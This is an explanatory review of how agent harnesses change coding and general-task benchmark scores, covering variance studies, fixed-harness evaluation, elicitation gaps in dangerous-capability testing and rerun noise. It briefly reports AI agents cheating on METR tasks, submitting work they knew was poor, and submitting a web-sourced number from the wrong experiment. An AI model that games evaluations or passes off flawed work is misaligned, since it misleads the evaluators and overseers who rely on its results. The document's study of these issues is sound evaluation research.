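The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They chose these models because all three had nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard, at 44.6, 45.4 and 45.3. Each model attempted every task twice in each harness, for a total of 1,800 trials. The tasks, their order, the 50-step limit and the grading stayed the same.

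The minimal harness appended each step to the history, described every tool at length, passed on raw error messages and did not retry a failed tool call. The improved harness cut the context from a maximum of 200,000 tokens to 32,000 by summarising older steps and retrieving the five most relevant ones. It also offered fewer tools, gave errors in a structured form and retried calls that failed for temporary reasons. The full harness added a self-check at every step, a test for context drift every five steps, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier checkpoint.

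The scores below are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs. Variances are in squared points.

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

GLM-5.1, for example, averaged 58.2%. Its three scores lie 5.7, 1.7 and 7.3 points from that average, and the mean of the squared differences, 29.56, is its harness variance. The harness variance averages 18.48 over the three models and the model variance averages 2.37 over the three harnesses, so the ratio of harness variance to model variance is 7.8. The ratio was 8.7 in the first run and 6.8 in the second.

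Splitting the variance in the same table into three parts gives 0.56 for the model, 16.67 for the harness and 1.81 for the interaction between them. The harness accounts for 88% of the total. The 2.37 that the paper reports as model variance is mostly interaction, so the models hardly differed in their averages but responded somewhat differently to the harnesses.

The harness effect itself looks real. Every model improved at both steps, and scores rose by an average of 10 points from the minimal to the full harness. The transcripts suggest some reasons. In the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke other tests. The improved harness kept them to smaller edits. The full harness caught failed commands and tests that hadn't actually run, which agents had previously taken for progress. But each harness changed many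 things at once, so the scores can't show which change helped.

The ratio of 7.8 depends a lot on the experiment's design. Zhang and colleagues picked models that were nearly tied and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, which makes the denominator small and the numerator large. Leaving out the minimal harness, which few developers would use for a product, reduces the ratio to 3.3. Adding a fourth model that scored 10 points below the average of the other three in every harness would bring it below 1. The experiment shows that careful harness design can matter more than a choice among three similar models, but it doesn't estimate how much harnesses matter in general.

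The differences between models are also small for a test of this size. Within one harness, the best and worst models were 2.5 to 5 points apart. Suppose two models had different results on 20 of the 100 tasks. The standard error of the gap between their scores, which measures how much the gap would typically change with another sample of tasks, would then be about 4.5 points. Running the same tasks again can't remove this uncertainty. The two runs in each cell never differed by more than a point, but another 100 tasks could have put the models in a different order.

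The same caution applies to the ranking reversals. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine chances for two models to swap places, and they did so in six. GPT-5.4 led in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Six is the most reversals possible, because any two models can split at most two to one across three harnesses, which counts as two reversals. Ranking the models at random in each harness would produce six reversals 47% of the time. Models chosen for being nearly tied should produce roughly this result, so the count is weak evidence that particular harnesses favour particular models.

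Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the 7.8 ratio is universal, and they exclude short tasks and comparisons in which one model is far stronger. They concede that "comparable" has no firm definition, since they judged it from a leaderboard that mixes model and harness effects in the way they criticise. They also acknowledge that there is no agreed way to say how different two harnesses are, even though the harness variance depends on which harnesses a tester includes.

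These gaps make the thesis hard to refute. A crossed experiment on long tasks could in principle find more model variance than harness variance, which the paper says would count against the thesis. But a defender could reply that the models were not comparable. How well the experiment covers long tasks is also debatable, since annotators had judged that 91 of the 100 tasks would take a human less than an hour.

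Other studies have found a more even split between model and harness. *How good is your harness?* separates the two effects on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and finds that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), also finds large gaps between harnesses on that benchmark but rejects a "harness-only interpretation", because agents still need a model that is good at planning and coding. In *MedicalHarness*, which crossed five open models with five harnesses, the harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for only about a quarter of the variance. The harness's share evidently depends on which tasks, models and harnesses are tested.

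### What the paper asks testers to do

Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark submission to include a "harness card" that describes the harness in seven layers. This proposal doesn't depend on the ratio being 7.8, or even above 1, because a comparison of models has to take harnesses into account if they can move scores by several points. The last column of the table below gives Zhang and colleagues' own entries for the full harness.

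| Layer | What the card records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, what it can access, limits on time and steps | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | Which tools the model has, how the harness describes them and reports errors | Relevant tools only, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Maximum length, summaries, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, five retrieved steps |
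| Scheduling | The loop, stopping rule, retries and rollback | Three attempts, return to one of the last three checkpoints |
| Observability | Logs and other records | Full logs, ten saved checkpoints |
| Verification | Checks on outputs and results | Self-checks, output validation, anomaly detection |
| Governance | Permissions and points where a human must approve | List of permitted tools |

Disclosure alone doesn't make two scores comparable. Zhang and colleagues accept two methods for comparing models. A tester can run every model in the same locked harness, which gives a clean ranking that holds only for that harness. Or the tester can use a crossed design, with at least two models and two harnesses, and report the harness and model variances, the interaction and the number of reversals. A crossed design needn't be expensive. They put the cost of their three-by-three experiment at $216,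 though a single run on a harder benchmark can cost more than that. They oppose making one harness compulsory because any harness suits some models better than others, and a fixed one would leave out real improvements in harness design.

The card is the easiest part to adopt, and it clearly helps anyone trying to reproduce a score, but it is less useful for explaining one. The paper suggests that a reader could compare two cards to find the source of a difference in scores, but if the cards differ in five layers, the reader still can't tell which of them mattered. Finding out requires an experiment that changes one layer at a time, which the paper leaves to future work. A card also can't stop a developer from trying twenty harnesses and submitting only the best result, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

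Some leaderboards already include part of this information. Vals AI, for instance, lists a harness beside each model, mostly mini-SWE-agent but sometimes Claude Code or Cursor's command-line product. A name provides much less information than the proposed card, because a harness's prompts and limits can change between versions, but it does let readers see that two rows may differ in more than the model.

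### Agents are deployed whole

One objection is that credit for a score should not be divided between the model and the harness. A company that buys a coding agent gets both together, and its programmers never use either one alone. They care whether the agent fixes the bug, so splitting the score looks artificial.

Zhang and colleagues agree that this view fits deployment. The company should choose the best combination, and a better harness benefits it. But many people read leaderboards as rankings of models, and use them to decide which models to fund or which research to pursue. A ranking that partly reflects unstated differences between harnesses can mislead them, even if every score on it correctly describes an agent.

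That reply justifies disclosure, but the model's contribution may still not be a single number. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9 points below Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent and more than 35 points above it in Claude Code. The average of those two results would describe neither harness, and adding a third harness would change it. When the interaction between model and harness is that large, the full grid of scores, with the harnesses named, is the most informative way to compare the models.

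## The view that models should be compared in one fixed, simple harness

Testing every model in every harness takes a separate run for each pair, and many testers only want to know which of two models is better. They can run every model in the same harness instead. Adding a new model then takes one run, and a developer can't raise a model's score by building better software around it.

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. It compares the shared harness to a wind tunnel, which keeps the density, temperature and speed of the air the same for each wing tested. Any difference in the readings must then come from the wings, even though the tunnel is nothing like real flight.

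Some of the details that a shared harness holds constant are small, such as how it handles formatting errors in tool calls. If a model's tool call contains a stray comma, a strict harness counts the call as failed, while a lenient one repairs the text and continues. The same output can therefore make a trial fail in one harness but not in the other.

Zhu and colleagues limit their proposal to comparing models. They want companies to keep improving the harnesses in their products, but they argue that running a rival's model in such a product mostly tests how well the model works with software designed for another model.

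### Claw-Eval: identical code for every model

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) put this view into practice in *Claw-Eval*, a benchmark of 300 tasks ranging from office work with email and calendars to video editing and advising a simulated client. They ran 14 models in their own harness, which has 11 built-in tools and no model-specific prompts, retry rules or code branches. Anyone can check this in the published source.

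Ye and colleagues avoided product harnesses for two reasons. Products handle tools and retries differently, so a score would partly reflect the product's engineering. Products also change between releases, so nobody can reproduce a score after an update. Liu and Han (2026) report in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day.

Products can also break when a tester runs another company's model in them. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, connected open models to several coding products. Two of the models failed completely in Claude Code until the researchers worked around a conflict over context length. Codex stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges and never produced an edit, so the researchers left it out.

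Running every model in identical code still leaves some choices open, such as the reasoning budget. Ye and colleagues gave each model the highest budget it offers and also measured the effect of a lower one. Going from low to high raised the share of general tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in all three trials by 23.6 points, but GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7. Giving every model a low budget would have looked just as fair, but it would have lowered Gemini's score far more than GPT-5.4's.

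### What mini-SWE-agent contains

The best-known small harness is mini-SWE-agent, by the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a December 2025 newsletter post giving its authors' own views, says that a standard harness like this one is usually enough for comparing models, but that finding the limits of what current AI can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. The post also warns against adapting the harness to each model, because the tester can end up tuning it to the benchmark.

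The project's page, *The minimal AI software engineering agent*, puts the main agent class at about 100 lines of Python, with a little more code for the environment, the model and the start of a run. Its design is easy to describe in full:

- The model has one tool, the command line program bash. To read, search or edit a file, it has to write a shell command.
- Each command runs as a separate process. If the model changes directory in one command, the next command starts from the original directory again.
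- The harness never shortens or rearranges the history. It adds each output and each result to the end, so the transcript is exactly what the model saw.

In the notation used earlier, the next context cₜ₊₁ is just cₜ followed by yₜ and oₜ₊₁. The instructions and tool descriptions sent with every step are also short. Liu and Han measured them at about 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code.

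The same team built SWE-agent in 2024 and concluded a year later that more capable models no longer needed most of its special commands. Liu and Han's results fit this, since mini-SWE-agent did about as well as Claude Code on average. SWE-bench now has a "Bash Only" leaderboard that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent to compare them like for like. All the results Epoch AI currently shows for DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, also come from this harness.

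Even a harness as small as mini-SWE-agent changes. Version 1 picked the command out of the model's text, while version 2 uses the model's built-in format for tool calls, and according to SWE-bench, results from the two aren't necessarily comparable. Epoch AI also significantly upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Zhu and colleagues propose numbering every release of a shared harness, reporting that number with each score, and not comparing scores directly across releases. Testers can do this with mini-SWE-agent because its old code stays available, but it is much harder with a product whose old versions may stop working.

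### Can one harness suit every model?

The variance split from the previous section shows what a shared harness removes. Write a model's score as

B(M, H) = μ + m + h + i,

where μ is the average over the whole grid, m is how far the model is above or below that average, h is the same for the harness, and i is the interaction for this pair. For two models in the same harness, the gap is

B(M₁, H) − B(M₂, H) = (m₁ − m₂) + (i₁ − i₂).

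Comparing models in the same harness cancels the harness term h, but not the interaction between model and harness. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 50 coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each scored 34 points lower in the generalist harness than in SWE-agent, so the gap between them was 22 points in both. But o4-mini scored 48 points lower, so its distance from the other two depended on the harness. On CORE-Bench Hard, the interaction was large enough to reverse the order of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1.

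Ye and colleagues checked their own harness for this kind of bias, because they had modelled it partly on Claude Code and it might have favoured Claude. They measured how often the harness rejected a tool call for not fitting the required format. The rate was 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Four models from other companies had lower rates than Opus, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1.1%.

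This is decent evidence against a bias in the format of tool calls. Opus led the overall ranking for passing all three trials despite its higher rate, while DeepSeek V3.2, with 1.5% of calls rejected, came twelfth of 14. But the check is incomplete, because Ye and colleagues list only the six models with the lowest rates. The rate across all 14 is 3.3%. If every model made the same number of calls, the other eight would average about 4.7%, and one of them could be much higher. The count also doesn't capture calls that have the right format but are a clumsy way for that model to work.

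The interface a harness uses to call the model can also affect scores. Epoch AI's post cites a report from the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through the company's own interface than through the standard one most testers use. A tester who uses the standard interface for every model therefore puts this one at a disadvantage.

A harness tuned for one model is a particularly bad choice for comparing others. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds harnesses for security tasks. A harness it built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. The same harness raised Gemma-4-31B's by 24.5 points, less than the 32.2 points Gemma gained from a harness built for it. These results favour a plain, untuned harness, though being plain doesn't make a harness neutral. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared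 five models across several collections of tasks, and for four of the models the best harness changed from one collection to another.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) proposes a compromise: the harness executes actions by the same rules for every model but gives each model family the kind of tools it trained with. With a simple loop of this type, the models matched or beat their developers' published scores, within the margin of error, in 61 of 66 cases. This approach reduces the handicap from unfamiliar tools, but the tester has to decide which tools suit each model, which brings back some of the tuning that a fixed harness was supposed to prevent.

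### Models that trained in one harness

Developers train models on transcripts from particular harnesses, which can fit the models to those harnesses. Thangarajah and colleagues tested how such models perform when they are moved to other harnesses. They compared the SWE-bench Verified scores of four open models with extra training for coding, and of the two models they were built from, in four harnesses. These included OpenHands, an open harness that many developers use to collect training data, and OpenCode, an open coding product.

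| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (starting model) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Other papers quote the Nebius model's 29-point drop between OpenHands, where it trained, and mini-SWE-agent, but two losses in the table are larger. SWE-Lego fell by 44 points in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode couldn't parse its tool calls. Nex-N1 fell by 35 points in mini-SWE-agent, although it had trained on several formats.

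Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the extra training caused the divergence, because the starting models' scores varied less across harnesses. They did vary less in points, but Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score (21 points) between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, while the three models trained from it lost between 29% and 69%. So mini-SWE-agent was hard for these small models with or without the training. All four trained models still beat their starting models there. For Nebius, training added 24.5 points in OpenHands and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent, so it would be more accurate to say that most of the gain didn't transfer than that the model lost an ability. Five of the six OpenHands scores come from earlier reports. The researchers produced the sixth, for Qwen3-32B, and all the scores in the other three harnesses.

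Their own training experiment had a similar result. They trained another Qwen model on 576 successful transcripts from Claude Code, hoping to teach it planning habits that would carry over to any harness. It gained 10 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They emphasise that some of the gain transferred, but most of it did not carry over to the other two harnesses.

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) offers an explanation based on small web tasks. Training shifts a model's preferences towards the actions that work best in its training harness. When the researchers let a model send several clicks at once, it did worse at first because it was used to single clicks. After more training, it beat a model that had kept training with single clicks. A test before that extra training would have measured the model's unfamiliarity with the new harness more than the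 harness's value.

Defenders of the fixed harness can reply that a model that works only in familiar software has a real weakness, which a test should expose. That is reasonable if the tester wants to know how general a skill is, but less so if users will run the model in the familiar harness. The choice of harness matters a great deal for these four models, which were within 4.5 points of one another in OpenHands but 22 points apart in mini-SWE-agent, where they also ranked in a different order.

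The problem may shrink if developers train models in more harnesses. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this improved skills such as recovering from errors and tracking the state of a task, and helped models cope when the harness changed. But Nex-N1's fall suggests that variety in the training data isn't always enough.

### When the harness makes the decisions

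A fixed harness can also handle so much of the task that it hides the differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from a simulated online service. The service delivers the records in pages, sometimes returns errors, and mixes in duplicates and summary rows that the agent should remove. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100 in the standard harness, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

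The harness was retrying failed requests, turning the pages, removing duplicates and submitting the result by itself. The researchers therefore compared three levels of support:

- At L0, the harness makes all the important decisions and the model only fills in a few blanks.
- At L1, the harness turns the pages and writes the final file. The model decides only whether to retry or skip after an error.
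- At L2, the model does everything, including writing out the cleaned records and submitting them.

They also replaced the grader, which had checked the form of the answer and gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. The new score, F1, reaches 1 only if the agent submits every correct record and nothing else. In a test of seven models on one task, all seven submitted identical data at L0 and scored 1. At L2, four still scored 1, GPT-4o averaged 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0. In a larger L2 test with five tasks, eight models averaged from 0 to 0.974, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

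No model chose to skip in any of 120 trials at L1, so L1 showed no difference between them in skipping. The L1 results do help explain the zeros at L2. Llama fetched about 83% of the records at L1 but submitted an empty result at L2, so its zero partly reflects trouble with writing out a long list and is weak evidence of how it would handle errors. Giving models more to do separates them better, but some of the separation may come from chores that the tester didn't mean to measure.

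Zhang, Motaali and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let D_claimed be the decisions that a test claims to measure and D_model the decisions that the harness leaves to the model. A score can support a claim about the model's ability only if

D_claimed ⊆ D_model,

that is, if every decision in the claim is one the model actually makes. If a test claims to measure recovery from errors and the harness does all the retrying, the tester should either hand the retrying to the model or describe the score as belonging to the whole agent.

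This is a good argument against a large fixed harness and, to some extent, for a small one. In mini-SWE-agent, the model picks every command and decides how to respond to every error. But what a harness leaves out can also affect scores. Because mini-SWE-agent never shortens the history, a trial ends when the text no longer fits in the context window. Liu and Han saw this in 11 of 45 trials with Qwen3.8-27B on hard tasks. Most of those trials were on tasks that the model also failed in two harnesses that do shorten the history, so the effect on its score was probably small.

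The paper's evidence from outside ComtradeBench is thin. On τ-bench, switching among the benchmark's four built-in harnesses changed one model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed the models' ranking. But each score came from one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

### What a fixed-harness score supports

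Suppose model A solves 70% of a task set in mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6 and model B solves 60%, with the same limits and enough tasks to rule out chance. The tester can conclude that A is better than B at these tasks in that harness, and that better engineering around A isn't the reason. If the grader recognises correct work and the model makes the relevant decisions, the tester can also fairly attribute the gap to the models. Anyone with access to both models and the same harness version can check the result.

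Model A's win in one harness doesn't mean it would win in another. Thangarajah and colleagues want developers to report at least one score from a harness that the model didn't train in, and preferably several. A second harness would at least reveal a large interaction between model and harness, but it would require another run per model.

The score also doesn't predict how well A would work in a product. Zhu and colleagues argue that a model that fails a controlled test is unlikely to succeed in practice, like a candidate who fails a written exam. Nex-N1 is a counterexample, scoring 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 50.8% in Claude Code. *MultiVerse* (2026) compared a bare harness with four that people use in practice, across twelve models. Models with low scores in the bare harness tended to gain slightly more from the others, but a low score didn't reliably predict which pairs of model and harness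 would benefit. So a low score in a simple harness isn't evidence that a task is beyond the model, which might still complete it in a harness designed to get its best performance.

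## The view that safety tests should use the strongest harness available

Testers who have to judge whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's network need to know how much it could do in the best harness anyone might build for it, because attackers won't limit themselves to the testers' software. A weaker harness is good enough for ranking models, as long as it holds them all back equally.

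Evaluators of dangerous capabilities treat a score as a lower bound on what a model can do, since a failure in one harness doesn't rule out success in another. People also keep improving harnesses after the test, so an unchanged model can later do more than it could during the test.

### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common methods such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line, choosing the best of several attempts, and having copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research in which such methods improved results about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

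The elicitation gap is the amount by which a test falls short of the model's best performance. In the earlier notation, where B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H,

gap = max B(M, H′) − B(M, H),

where H is the tester's harness and the maximum covers every harness H′ that the people of concern could build or obtain. The gap therefore depends on who those people are. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A government's hackers could build a system of cooperating agents that an amateur couldn't, though the amateur might download one once somebody publishes it.

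A weak harness can make a model appear to fall below a safety threshold that it actually exceeds. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model's weights if the model can solve at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 42 in the tester's harness, so the developer releases the weights. Six months later, somebody publishes a harness in which the same model solves 57. The tester's score was at least 15 points too low, and the developer can't take the weights back. Even if every rival model's score was too low by the same amount, so that the tester ranked the models correctly, the decision to release would still have been wrong.

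The developer could have left a margin by acting at 35 tasks instead of 50. With a threshold T and a margin m, the developer acts whenever the measured score reaches T − m, so a model that can reach T goes unrestricted only if the test understates its score by more than m. But a margin as wide as 15 tasks also restricts a model that scores 36 and could never get past 40.

Both ideas have entered policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's AI Code of Practice must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what potential misusers could do and how people will ordinarily use the model. METR's template safety framework (2025), which draws on the code, also calls for "appropriate safety margins".

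How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the gap, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### METR found no gain from Claude Code or Codex

METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that METR expects an agent using the model to complete half the time. Some readers suspected that METR's general-purpose harnesses understated this figure, given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI have put into their own coding products.

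In February 2026, METR published a test of that suspicion. It had already run Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. It had run GPT-5 in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step, has the model rate them and executes the highest-rated one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a new task suite and platform, gave standard estimates of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 (95% interval 170 to 729) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (117 to 480). METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its later figures differ.

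METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens per trial to check whether it had run short, and the estimate barely changed.

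The products may have had no advantage because their developers built them mainly for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user. In one trial, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but still submitted it.

The test could have missed a moderate gain, because the top of each model's interval is about four times the bottom. The comparison between harnesses is more precise than that, though, because both ran the same tasks. METR also thinks that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model specialised for coding, might work better with Codex. It doubts that this would more than double the horizon, but even a doubling would be a large change for a model close to a threshold.

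An earlier METR evaluation makes that explanation less likely. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model in the specialised line, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's harness and less than an hour in Codex, though on somewhat different tasks. A tester who assumed that the developer's product was the strongest harness would have badly underestimated this model. These results are good evidence that the products couldn't get much more out of the models than METR's harnesses did, but they can't show how far either kind of harness falls below the best one possible.

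### Larger gaps on general tasks

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found much larger differences on GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on questions involving web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. He published his hypotheses before collecting the data. He tested five models on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three trials per question in each of three harnesses. Of the 6,255 planned trials, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

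The first harness was a ReAct loop. In the second, the model took turns as a planner, an actor with tools and a rater that decided whether the answer was good enough. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2, excluding trials affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface. The last column compares only the two harnesses with planners, which had identical tools.

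| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute | Gap across all three (points) | Gap with identical tools (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 4 |

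Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. At Level 1 this held within the Claude family, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap. He concludes that a score from one harness is an estimate for that harness only, and that better models won't necessarily close the elicitation gap.

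In the last column, where the tools are the same, the gap does shrink within the Claude family, from 26 points to 3 to 1. The other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor, while ReAct had a web browser and no text editor. Much of the 28-point gap for Opus may therefore come from the tools, or from having any plan at all, since the two planning harnesses performed almost equally well. Tools are part of a harness, so this is still an elicitation gap, but a tester could close it by trying another search tool instead of designing a more elaborate loop.

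The interface fault adds more doubt, because the gap for Opus falls from 28 points to 14 if the affected trials count as failures. The fault occurred after the software had removed older tool calls from the history, which probably happened more often on long, hard questions, so the true gap is likely between the two figures. Starace also switched off reasoning for every model to save money, so even the best scores in the table may be well below what these models can do.

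He also cites a similar, older result. Pimpale and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

### How CORE-Bench came to be solved

Estimates can also change quickly. In late November 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard with CORE-Agent. The following week, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini told them it scored 78% with Claude Code, which they confirmed after three days of checking.

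Carlini had also found grading errors. Some tasks penalised tiny rounding differences, and others had more than one reasonable reading. The team checked the answers by hand, marked eight more tasks as correct and removed another because its data were no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%, which *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* announced on 3 December. The new harness accounts for 36 points of the rise and the corrections for 17.

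The team had prepared a private set of papers to use once an agent passed 80%. The model first scored 42%, but it passed 80% within about a week. The change of harness alone raised its score to just below the threshold, and corrected grading raised it above. Claude Code also improved the scores of two other models, Sonnet 4 (from 33% to 47%) and Sonnet 4.5 (from 44% to 62%), but Opus 4.1 did worse with it. The team had assumed that one harness would work for every model, and now considered looking for harnesses that suit particular models.

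CORE-Agent was the strongest harness for one model and the weakest for another in tests by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They corrected the faulty tasks, closed shortcuts that had let agents find answers without reproducing the work, and added new tasks, bringing the total to 39. On this version, Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 36 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.4 solved only 20 in CORE-Agent and 37 in Codex.

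The gap for Opus 4.5 also shrank. The model solved 32 tasks in CORE-Agent and 35 in Claude Code, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the tasks and some settings had changed, this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that faults in the old tasks contributed to the large harness effect.

Nadgir and colleagues also found that the harness changed how the model worked. GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of trials in CORE-Agent but in only 1% in Codex. Reading a figure usually worked if the paper's code had run properly. When agents read a figure because they had given up on the code, they were right only about half the time. In one such failure, GPT-5.4 found its data folder empty because of a broken link, searched the web for the published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex, it ran the code, fixed a crash and got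 the right answer.

### What testers can do without knowing the best harness

Testers can't prove that they have found the strongest harness, as CORE-Bench illustrates, but they can report how thoroughly they searched and leave a margin for error. METR did both in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It tried other harnesses, checked whether more tokens would help, and read failed transcripts for signs of faulty tasks. OpenAI also assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR relied on this assurance without verifying it independently.

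To allow a margin, METR projected OpenAI's progress on pessimistic assumptions and estimated a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose the dangers it was considering, such as AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. METR meant this margin to cover future models, but it also offers some protection against better harnesses. Such a harness would have had to lengthen the model's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes more than sevenfold to reach 20 hours.

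That argument works only while models score well below the danger level and the test can still measure them. METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A tester can't use the time horizon to show that a model near that limit still has a comfortable margin, however good the harness.

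Searching for a better harness also takes time and money. METR's evaluations already take at least one to two weeks each. To limit the work, METR chooses and adjusts the harness on a small development set of tasks, then runs six trials of each task in a separate, larger set. Using separate tasks also guards against bias, because a tester who tries many harnesses on the same tasks and reports the highest score is partly selecting for luck.

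METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how large this bias can be. A hypothetical agent that matched the best result of any tested agent on every task would have had a time horizon of about 10 hours, several times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR used the figure to see how much its tasks could measure, and warned that it greatly overestimated ability. Cheating can also inflate a score, so a measured score is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine. Counting the trials in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cheated as successes would have raised its horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes.

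A modest search can still be worthwhile because, as Starace points out, running even one alternative harness can reveal whether a score is fragile. Better performance also doesn't have to cost more per task. In his experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a plan written in advance had the highest Level 2 accuracy and the lowest cost, at 23 cents per correct answer.

Comparing models is harder when each has its own harness, because a higher score may reflect more tuning of the harness. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting harnesses for two models in its original time-horizon study and put less effort into the others. The AI Security Institute says that elicitation methods often transfer poorly from one model to another, so equal effort doesn't guarantee equally good elicitation.

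This matters less for a threshold, since a tester can judge two models against the same limit without ranking them. But it matters for forecasts like METR's, which depend on a trend across successive models. If testers put more effort into each new model than into the last, progress will look faster than it is. In its protocol, the institute asks its researchers to start from a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and report methods that failed as well as those that worked. Publishing the baseline score beside the best one would show how much the search had raised the score. Anyone comparing models could then use the baseline scores, provided they all came from the same harness.

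## Does changing the harness move scores more than running the test again?

If a model scores three points higher after a tester moves it to a new harness, the harness may not be the cause, because a second run on the old harness might have raised the score as much. Liu and Han point out that a rerun is the cheapest control for a harness comparison and that most comparisons leave it out.

### How much a score moves by itself

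Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) measured how much scores vary when the same setup is run again. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 setups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 trials in total. Within a setup, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. That range tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better guide. Across the setups, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

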